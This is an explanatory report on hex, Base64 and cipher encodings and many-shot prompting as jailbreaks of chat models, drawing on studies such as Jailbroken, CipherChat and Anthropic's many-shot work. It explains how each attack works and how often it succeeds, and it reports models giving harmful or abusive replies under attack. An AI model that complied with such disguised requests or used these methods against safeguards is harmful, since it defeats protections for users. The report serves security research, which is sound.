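# Hexadecimal encoding and many-shot prompts as attacks on the safety training of chat models

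## How chat models read text and learn to refuse

A chat model is a program that continues text. It takes in a message and produces a reply one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models behind their chatbots. The models are trained on a large share of the public web, including harmful material, so developers also give them safety training, which uses examples and reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

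Hexadecimal encoding and many-shot prompting are two unusually simple jailbreaks. In the first, the attacker writes the request, or only its sensitive part, in hexadecimal, a standard way of representing text as pairs of digits and letters. In the second, the attacker puts dozens to hundreds of example exchanges before the real question, all showing an assistant that complies. Neither attack requires access to the inside of the model. The first uses the model's ability to read technical notation, and the second uses its ability to pick up a pattern from examples, both of which developers want a chat model to have.

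### Tokens and hexadecimal

Before a language model receives text, a separate piece of software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, the list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, most of them whole words. For a long time, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they did not receive the separate letters.

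Most models use a token list built by byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the procedure starts from single bytes, merges the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. Frequent strings end up as one token and rare strings as several. Other procedures split text differently. In web addresses, for example, byte-pair encoding often keeps "https" whole, while another method may split it into "http" and "s" (*Objective vs. Search*, 2026).

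Hexadecimal, or hex, encodes the bytes of a text rather than its words. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and hex writes each byte as two characters from a set of sixteen, 0 to 9 and A to F. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), an internet standard, defines the method as splitting the eight bits of a byte into two groups of four and looking up each group in a table. The capital letter G is byte 71, or 0100 0111 in binary. The first half is 4 and the second is 7, so G becomes 47. The same method turns "Good morning" into 47 6F 6F 64 20 6D 6F 72 6E 69 6E 67. The letter o appears as 6F each time, and 20 is the space.

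Anyone can decode hex because it has no key and its table is public, and free software does it instantly. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles text with a key, and a reader needs that key to recover it. Josefsson warns that an encoding like hex hides text from the eye but "does not provide any computational confidentiality", and mentions users who revealed a password by sharing a network log, unaware that the encoding did not protect it.

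A tokeniser, however, splits the two versions into almost entirely different tokens. "Good" and "morning" are common words, so the plain greeting usually takes about two tokens. Tokens in byte-pair encoding do not run across spaces, so the twelve hex pairs need at least twelve tokens, none of which is the token for "morning". Removing the spaces would change the splits, as would using another model's tokeniser. To answer the hex version, a model has to connect it with the plain words using what it learned in training. Models have had the chance to learn this connection because developers train them on public code as well as web pages, and code contains a lot of hex.

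### The context window and learning from examples

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. It has to hold the whole conversation, including any documents the user has pasted in and any instructions the company has added. The limit exists because the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Barolo gives a window of 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5, of which 272,000 are for input, and more than a million for some other models. Windows of this size can hold several books, or hundreds of short questions with their answers.

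Examples in the prompt change what a model does. Given the prompt "cat, chat; dog, chien; bread, pain; house", a capable model will supply "maison", although the prompt never mentions French or translation. Picking up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, so the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Each example question with its answer is called a shot, and the prompt above has three.

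Researchers first demonstrated the ability to learn from examples in a prompt in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and they still disagree about how it works. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tests this ability with a task where prior knowledge is of little help. Each example is a row of sixteen ones and zeros followed by a row of sixteen "evens" and "odds". The model gets no instructions and has to produce the second row for a new case. Scores rose with the number of examples, up to a point. Models can also learn a pattern of behaviour from examples, and the many-shot attack uses examples in which the assistant always complies.

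### Who is speaking

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The system role holds standing instructions from the service's operator, the user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Ackerman and Panickssery describe how training gives these roles their meaning. In training, system messages never tell the model to do something bad, and the model learns to follow them. Assistant messages show the behaviour developers want. User messages can contain anything, including typing errors, insults and harmful requests.

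OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, adds two roles, one for the developer of an application and one for the output of tools such as a web search. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and gives earlier assistant messages no authority of their own. The ranking is a target for training, and according to the document, current models do not fully meet it.

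The role labels don't prove who wrote a message, because the application sets them. A developer can send OpenAI's models a conversation containing "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Someone without developer access can still type a fake conversation into a single user message. The company hosting the model can respond by removing role markers from the user's text before the model reads it, a form of input sanitisation.

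### How training produces refusals

A model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: developers collect prompts with model answers and adjust the weights so that those answers become more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity that this training minimises as

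L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x is the prompt, y is the answer the developers want, and π is the probability the model gives to each token of that answer after the prompt and the tokens before it. The E is an average over the training set. If the set contains harmful prompts with refusals as their answers, the model learns to imitate the refusals along with everything else. It takes few of them. The same paper, citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues from 2023, reports that a share of about 5% is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

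Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), 256 safety examples cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with harmful prompts to 2 or 3%. When the examples taught a bare statement of refusal, the model also answered only 48% of a test set of harmless questions designed to look harmful, and with 2,048 examples it answered only 16%. When the examples gave only the reason for refusing, it answered 71% with either 256 or 1,024 examples. A few hundred examples can therefore teach a model to refuse, but they cannot cover every form a harmful request might take. That gap is the starting point for mismatched generalisation, the first explanation of why encoded requests work.

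Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring system is often another model, which developers train on pairs of better and worse answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its models, describes such pairs. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is the safe one, and the developers obtained some of the worse answers by running known jailbreaks. For a harmless prompt, the worse answer is a needless refusal.

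OpenAI changed how it scores answers in training for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), which are multiplied to give the reward, r = h × s. A thorough answer to a dangerous question has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal that points the user to a safe alternative has s = 1 and can still be rewarded for its helpfulness. OpenAI's earlier training rewarded a yes-or-no decision about the request. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with OpenAI's o3 model, which answered a technical question about setting off fireworks when it was worded neutrally but refused a differently worded request for the same information. Rewarding safe output makes the result depend less on how the question looks, which matters for an attack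 that changes only the question's appearance.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three safety training methods on three small models and found that the choice of method changes how a model computes a refusal. They wanted refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, that do not reduce general ability, and that developers can correct with small edits. No method met all three goals, and they caution against treating current training as a reliable defence.

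### Filters, and three ways of reaching a model

Safety training changes the model itself. A company can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check the prompt or the reply and can block either one. ChatGPT, for instance, combines a model with standing instructions and safety filters. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds of defence. The changes to the model include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the separate checks include detectors for suspicious prompts and a second language model that filters the first one's output.

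The model and the filters can fail separately. A request in hex may pass a filter that searches for forbidden words, but the model may then decode it and refuse. In other cases the model complies, but an output classifier that reads the finished answer in plain English blocks it before it reaches the user. When an attack fails, a tester often cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped it.

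A test therefore measures different things depending on how the tester reached the model. On a chat website, a visitor can normally write only in the user role, and the company controls the system message and the filters. A developer interface, or API, lets a program send messages directly. The developer can write instructions, invent past assistant replies and send thousands of requests automatically, but the model still runs on the company's machines, and the company can check the traffic. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The person running it controls the whole input, including the markers, and usually has no filter in place, so the test mostly measures the effect of the training and may overstate how well the same attack would work on a commercial website.

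### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies instead count a harmful question as a success if any attempt at it succeeds. Two studies can then report very different percentages for equally strong attacks.

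Some of the difference comes from the test questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful questions on which models had "failed" 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One of the questions asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten questions about political activities, there was only one where answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a set of 313 questions to avoid this problem, keeping only those that leading models refused and whose answers a person could check.

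The judge matters even more. A cheap method searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as success, but a reply can contain no refusal and still be useless. Souly and colleagues therefore score usefulness as well:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching was too high by an average of 0.48, while this score was off by 0.01. The same researchers found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. This is a particular concern with encoded requests, because a model may comply with a question it has partly misread.

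In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the scoring method. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested them on three small open-weight models. The success rate was 96.0% when scored by phrase-matching and 2.7% when scored by a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

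Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison of success rates. If α is the true success rate, and the judge correctly passes a share TPR of successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly wrongly passed failures on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

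An attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it is tried many times. Chat models pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. A 2023 study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, with 392 tries per question, and 31% for a rival method, with one try per question.

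Repeating a harmful request can make it appear to succeed even when no attack is used. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model, with the wording unchanged. With one try each, none succeeded under any of their judges. With 100 tries each, phrase-matching counted all 50 as successes and the stricter judge counted half, although some of the replies were incoherent. These percentages come from a small model running without a company's filters and would not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but more tries give more chances of a success on any system that answers partly at random.

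## 2023: encoded requests and the first explanation

Users discovered that chat models would answer some encoded requests before anyone had a good explanation. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted on Twitter that writing to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in Morse code worked as a jailbreak. Others shared prompts on Reddit and jailbreakchat.com. In *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) collected such attacks between May and September 2023, largely from websites and preprints, and sorted them into ten classes. One class was obfuscation, illustrated by a request written in Base64.

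Base64 is similar to hex. The same internet standard defines both, and neither uses a key. Each hex character encodes four bits of text, while each Base64 character encodes six, so Base64 needs 64 different characters and turns three bytes into four characters. "Good morning" becomes R29vZCBtb3JuaW5n, which is 16 characters long, compared with 24 in hex. Base64 is harder to decode by eye because the same letter is encoded differently depending on its position in a group of three bytes.

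### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails and used both to design and test new attacks.

Wei and colleagues called the first reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker can tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and in the training text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. If this explanation is right, such attacks should work in plain English and stop working when the detail that creates the conflict is removed. When they tested this on GPT-4, changing the required opening to "Hello!" cut the success rate from 22% to 6%. Another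 attack, a set of rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on 25% of prompts, and on none when the rules were reversed.

The second reason, mismatched generalisation, applies most directly to encodings. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can learn Base64 from the web without ever seeing a harmful Base64 request paired with a refusal, and it may then follow such a request as it would a harmless one. If this explanation is right, an encoding will work only on models that can read it, so new weaknesses will appear as models improve. An encoding should also stop working once safety training covers it.

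OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models and training data private, so Wei and colleagues could test all this only from the outside, and they described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes of jailbreaks were not sufficiently understood.

### What Base64 did to the models of 2023

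The experiment tested GPT-4, OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had announced that April. Newer models have long since replaced all three. The main test set had 32 harmful prompts, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from a collection of attacks on Anthropic's models, so the companies had already worked on requests like these. For a second set, GPT-4 wrote prompts and the researchers discarded any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer when asked plainly, which left 317. The researchers used the developer interfaces, but in all but one attack they changed only the user's message, as a visitor to a chat website could.

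They labelled every reply by hand, including almost 3,000 for the smaller set, as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the question, or unclear. Unclear replies included those from models that had misunderstood the question. For example, one model misread an encoded question about guns as a question about fonts and listed some font websites. They did not record whether harmful answers were accurate or useful.

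In the basic Base64 attack, both the request and the model's reply had to be in Base64. It succeeded on 34% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% for the same prompts in plain English. Encoding only the request gave rates of 9% and 0%, and encoding only the reply gave 6% and 3%. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. These numbers are weak evidence for that, because the difference on GPT-4 is a single prompt and the difference on Claude is in the opposite direction. The much larger effect of encoding both is more convincing. In their explanation, the words a model has already written help steer it towards a refusal, but less effectively when those words are in Base64. If so, the Base64 attack was not purely a case of mismatched generalisation, since it also partly exploited competing objectives.

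Wei and colleagues also combined Base64 with techniques of that other kind. The most successful combination had a success rate of 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3. On the 317 new prompts, the rates were 93% and 87%. These figures show how weak the safety training of the time was against a determined attacker, but not how much of the success came from the encoding.

The clearest support for the idea that an encoding works only on a model that can read it came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which resisted Base64 because it could not understand it. Base64 succeeded on 3% of prompts, the same as plain English. The model refused only 6% of the encoded prompts and gave unclear replies to the other 91%. It also failed a harmless control question in Base64, whose answer was "unicorn". Its safety training was no stronger than GPT-4's, since the most popular role-play prompts from jailbreakchat.com succeeded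 more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

The harm that the successful replies could have done is less certain. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) tested Base64 on GPT-4 and scored the replies with two automatic judges. A search for refusal phrases counted 87.13% of attempts as successes, while Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, counted 0.00%. Neither kind of judge suits encoded text, because a phrase search cannot match a refusal written in Base64 and a classifier may miss the harm in an answer it cannot decode. The hand labels from 2023 are more trustworthy than either figure, though they come from only 32 prompts.

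Souly and colleagues later ran 37 jailbreaks, many of them from *Jailbroken*, on three models, and most scored well below the rates first reported. They attributed the lower scores to a loss of capability, which they observed when they used the same jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions, which it had no reason to refuse, and when they tested them on Dolphin, a model trained without safety restrictions. Unusual encodings seemed to be among the jailbreaks that reduced capability the most. The loss may be smaller in newer models, judging by the title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study of 28 jailbreaks, including Base64.

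### CipherChat, and a cipher that encoded nothing

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) appeared a month after *Jailbroken* and tested a wider range of encodings with a framework called CipherChat. Its prompt had three parts: instructions that cast the model as an expert in a cipher, an explanation of how the cipher works, and three enciphered exchanges in which the assistant gave unsafe answers. The whole prompt went into the system role, so the attack assumed a developer's access, which Wei and colleagues had mostly ruled out.

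The English ciphers were Morse code, the Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter three places along the alphabet), Atbash (which reverses the alphabet) and ASCII. ASCII is the closest to hex, because hex writes out the number that ASCII assigns to each letter. The Chinese ciphers were four standard character encodings. The questions came from a Chinese safety benchmark, with 199 in each of 11 domains, including crime, privacy, insults and mental health. GPT-4 served as the judge, and its judgments on questions about crime matched human labels 96.3% of the time on average.

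GPT-4, the stronger model, again gave unsafe replies more often than GPT-3.5. Averaged over all the domains, ASCII produced unsafe replies 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on GPT-4, while the best Chinese encoding produced them 17.4% and 45.2% of the time. GPT-3.5 could not hold a conversation in Morse code or the Caesar cipher. The researchers also made up ciphers by scrambling the alphabet at random, and these failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt. This fits the view that models could use the other ciphers only because those ciphers appeared in their pre-training data.

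The test counted many kinds of reply as "unsafe", however. Some of the questions were ones any model should answer, such as whether using a phone for a long time harms the eyes. GPT-4 on its own gave sensible advice, but under CipherChat it replied with sarcasm, and the researchers list this exchange among their examples of unsafe output. The rate of unsafe replies came close to 100% for insults, unfairness and mental health, where the replies were often cruel to the user. The questions about crime are closer to what *jailbreak* usually means, and neither model gave unsafe replies to them in plain English.

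The most revealing variant was SelfCipher, which used no cipher. The question, the examples and the reply were all in ordinary English, and only the instructions claimed that the conversation would take place in code. On questions about crime it produced unsafe replies 38.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 70.9% on GPT-4, about as often as the real ciphers. Yuan and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the prompt. These are the percentages of unsafe replies from GPT-4 to the English questions about crime:

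| Cipher | Full prompt | No instructions | No examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 55.3 | 60.8 | few valid replies | 39.7 |
| Caesar | 73.4 | 52.8 | few valid replies | 25.6 |
| ASCII | 68.3 | 57.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| SelfCipher | 70.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

SelfCipher needed both the instructions and the unsafe examples, and it almost stopped working when either was removed. Encoding cannot explain its success, because nothing was encoded. The framing and the examples must have caused it, and the other CipherChat prompts included them too. When harmless examples replaced the unsafe ones in the ASCII prompt, they still showed GPT-4 how ASCII worked, but its rate of unsafe responses fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. Most of the apparent effect of encoding therefore came from three unsafe examples. Their use resembled, on a smaller scale, the many-shot attack that researchers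 described in 2024.

With harmless examples, Morse code and the Caesar cipher still produced unsafe replies 39.7% and 25.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the same arrangement in plain English. For these two, the encoding itself had a substantial effect. The table suggests that mismatched generalisation was real but varied greatly in size between encodings, and that a headline rate for a "cipher attack" could not show how large it was.

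Yuan and colleagues suggested that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own, which the SelfCipher instructions bring out. As evidence, they showed that GPT-4, given the SelfCipher prompt, would answer strings of nonsense in a similar style. They also found that replacing the reference to a cipher with "English" in the instructions cut the rate to 1.0%, and offered a simpler explanation, that telling a model not to use natural language might take it outside its safety training. This would extend mismatched generalisation from unfamiliar text to unfamiliar situations. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, since almost any successful jailbreak is unfamiliar in some respect.

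### Does safety have to be as sophisticated as capability?

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. They argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because safety training has to cover every new ability. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow requests in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, but that GPT-5 might. They also argued that a weaker model used as a filter cannot flag a harmful request written in Base64 if it cannot read Base64.

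The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both studies supported the first half of this argument, but both models came from one company. Yuan and colleagues also found an exception in Claude 2, Anthropic's next model. It gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of its replies to the questions about crime was unsafe. So the attack could fail even when a model could read the encoding. A filter does not need to be sophisticated to handle public encodings such as Base64 or hex, because ordinary software can decode the text before the filter checks it. The argument for sophisticated filters is stronger when a model invents the disguise. When Wei and colleagues asked the models to disguise requests in their own way, GPT-4 wrote Spanish in look-alike symbols, which no standard decoder would handle.

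One obvious answer to mismatched generalisation is safety training on more kinds of input, and Yuan and colleagues recommended including enciphered text. Earlier tests of Claude v1.3 had shown that targeted training could stop one kind of attack without stopping another. Anthropic seems to have trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It even refused a harmless question in the same kind of role-play. Yet Base64 encoding still worked on more than a third of the prompts.

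Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, tested the effect of the amount of training data more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse, using either 800 or 5,000 harmful requests along with a larger number of harmless ones. Even the smaller set was enough to teach the model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Both versions did poorly against four kinds of attack missing from the training data, including SelfCipher. The larger set helped, mainly against requests reworded in the past tense or as persuasion.

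Wang and colleagues argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training on bare refusals failed to bring it out. They sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and judged the model by the safest one. The success rate of SelfCipher fell below 10%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that refused only 2% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 128 independent tries about 92% of the time. More persuasively, the model handled unseen attacks better after they trained it to reason about a request before answering. None of the four attacks used a real encoding, though, so the experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar framing than about Base64 or hex.

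OpenAI had used a similar approach with o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught o1 the text of the company's safety rules and trained the model to apply them in its reasoning. Barak, who had posted the Morse code jailbreak the year before, was one of the researchers. The announcement's main example is a ROT13 request in the format used by Wei and colleagues. In 2023, 62% of GPT-4's replies to such requests had been unclear. o1 decoded the message letter by letter, identified it as a request for help avoiding the police and an attempt to trick the model, and refused. OpenAI selected this single example, and the announcement gives no separate success rate for encoded requests. The example does show that a model's ability to decode can support its safety training if that training applies to the decoded text.

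## April 2024: hundreds of examples in one prompt

Much of CipherChat's success in 2023 came from three examples of an assistant giving unsafe answers. Other researchers that year tried such examples without a cipher, but many models' context windows could hold only a few. By April 2024 some could hold hundreds, and a team led by Anthropic published a study of how an attacker could use the extra space.

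### Attacks with a handful of examples

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, called the method "few-shot hacking". In their example, a user gives a model mislabelled sentences, such as a compliment marked "negative", and then asks it to label a new one. To them, a *jailbreak* was any input that makes a model abandon its operator's task, such as getting a model told to translate into Spanish to produce Hindi instead. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about harmful requests.

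It is hard to judge automatically whether an attack has succeeded. Rao and colleagues checked the outputs with simple programs, such as one that identified the language of a translation, and also asked GPT-4 whether the model had kept to its task. The two methods disagreed on about 39% of outputs. The attack text sometimes misled GPT-4 too, even though it was only judging the outputs.

In October 2023, Wei, Wang and Wang tested the method on harmful requests in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. (Zeming Wei, the first author, is not the Wei of *Jailbroken*.) They tried 100 requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and placed up to five harmful questions, each with a full harmful answer, before each request. The success rate was 0% without examples, 10% with one, 18% with three and 44% with five. The researchers picked the examples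 at random, and the examples did not have to be on the same subject as the request.

However, the answers in the examples had to be complete for the attack to work. When the researchers cut each answer down to an opening sentence that offered help, Vicuna also produced only such a sentence, which they counted as a failed attack. The model seems to have copied the form of the examples as well as their compliance.

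A later revision of the paper went up to 20 examples and added stronger models. GPT-4 complied with none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, after one example, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. Testing with only five examples would have made GPT-4 seem safe from this attack. The smaller models had context windows of about 4,000 tokens, which held at most 15 examples, and only ten for Llama 2 because its long system message used up part of the space.

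### Longer context windows

That limit was already disappearing. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's public summary of its study, says the usual context window at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could take in a million tokens or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists windows of 8,000 tokens for Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023 and 32,000 for a version of GPT-4 that June. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) credits Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first window of a million tokens, in early 2024. Meta's Llama 4 later reached 10 million.

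A large context window helps an attacker only if the model can use the text in it. Epoch AI found that this ability was improving even faster than the windows were growing. On two tests of long inputs, the length at which the best models were still 80% accurate rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

Epoch AI also estimated that the longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. That pace did not last, since it would have produced windows of hundreds of millions of tokens by 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, OpenAI raised the default window of its GPT-6.1 Sol model in two of its products from 272,000 tokens to 500,000, with a maximum of a million. In December 2026, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) advertised a 4-million-token window. All of these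 windows are far larger than the many-shot attack required in 2024.

### How the experiment worked

In April 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues extended the attack from a handful of examples to hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which they later presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The examples formed a fictitious conversation between a user and an assistant, which the target model received together with the real question as a single input. The researchers generated the examples with an internal Anthropic model that followed instructions but had never been trained to refuse.

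They ran the attack in three settings, and most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

For the first setting, malicious requests, the internal model wrote about 10,000 questions that would break the usage policies of large AI companies. The researchers drew 200 at random from each category and checked by hand that a direct answer could be harmful. They reported results for four topics: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.

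The second setting was a personality test of yes-or-no questions, which measured whether the model would claim traits such as psychopathy, narcissism or a belief that the ends justify the means. In the examples, the assistant always gave the answer that fitted the trait.

The third setting used 568 harmless questions that people had written, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera. In the examples, the assistant replied to questions like these with abuse. The attack succeeded if the model also insulted the user.

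The researchers used Claude 2.0, prompted with about 12 labelled examples, to classify each reply to a malicious request as a refusal or potentially harmful. On 2,000 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled, this classifier was right about 98% of the time. When the attack prompt contained only one example, it classified fewer than 1% of replies as harmful on every topic, so it seldom mistook a refusal for a harmful answer. It did not check whether a harmful answer was correct or detailed enough to use, so the success rates measure how often the models answered more than how dangerous the answers were.

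The team also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular answer. This value falls as the answer becomes more likely, and it can reveal a change while successful attacks are still too rare to count. It fell according to a power law as the number of examples grew.

### What happened to Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues summarise the result for Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack did not work at all with five examples and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for malicious requests go up to 205 examples. These are the percentages of harmful replies:

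| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With eight examples or fewer, the attack had almost no effect, so a company that tested Claude 2.0 only with short prompts would have found nothing wrong. The rates climbed steeply with more examples. Even with 205, though, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the questions about violence and hate, so "consistently" does not mean nearly every time.

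The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long, and the researchers saw no plateau up to that length. The table supports this finding for three of the topics, where the rate rose by 10 to 21 percentage points between 128 and 205 examples. On discrimination it rose by only 3 points, which could be a plateau or chance. The paper gives no error bars, and outsiders could not rerun the experiment exactly because the data and code belong to Anthropic.

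The length of these prompts also explains why the attack was new. If the longest ones held between 205 and 256 examples, each example took up roughly 300 tokens. A window of 4,000 tokens would have had room for about 13 examples, and Claude 2.0 almost always refused when given that few.

Insults required far fewer examples. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 abusive more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. Insults are probably easier to elicit because the question is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse and only has to adopt the tone of the earlier replies.

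### Five models and a personality test

The team tested whether the weakness was specific to Claude by giving the psychopathy questions to five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. About 128 examples were enough for every model to adopt the behaviour, and with enough examples all five gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time. The team left out Google's models because Google did not provide the probabilities it needed for the analysis.

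The five models came from four companies and differed greatly in size, so a mistake in one company's training is unlikely to be the cause. But the comparison covers only the easiest kind of question, a choice between two words, where a model answering at random would match the trait about half the time. A model that claims to be a psychopath also gives the attacker nothing useful. The detailed results for malicious requests come from Claude 2.0 alone.

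### The HarmBench replication

A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 using its own code and a public test set called HarmBench, which other researchers had released earlier in 2024. HarmBench contains harmful requests and a standard way of scoring the replies. The group used HarmBench's 200 standard requests, on subjects including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. For the examples, it took compliant answers that various models had given in HarmBench's published results.

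With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. Claude 2.0 had been one of the most resistant models in HarmBench's own tests. The best earlier method that did not need access to the model's weights was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. It had succeeded on 2%.

The gap is large, but PAIR only rewrites a single request, while the many-shot attack also invents a conversation history. The judges also differed. Anil and colleagues used GPT-4, which agreed with HarmBench's labels on 91% of a large sample. Where they disagreed, the HarmBench label was usually "harmful". A judge that labels fewer replies harmful would make the many-shot attack look weaker, so the difference in judges probably does not explain its lead.

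The 31% on HarmBench is far below the rates of nearly 100% on the personality test, even though both tests used 128 examples. The main reason is that the tasks differ. A HarmBench reply counts only if it carries out the harmful request or clearly attempts to, so a one-word answer is not enough. The requests are also the kind that safety training targets most directly. Claude 2.0's results on the team's own malicious requests are a fairer comparison. With 128 examples, they average 46% across the four topics, and the 29% for violence and hate is slightly below the HarmBench result.

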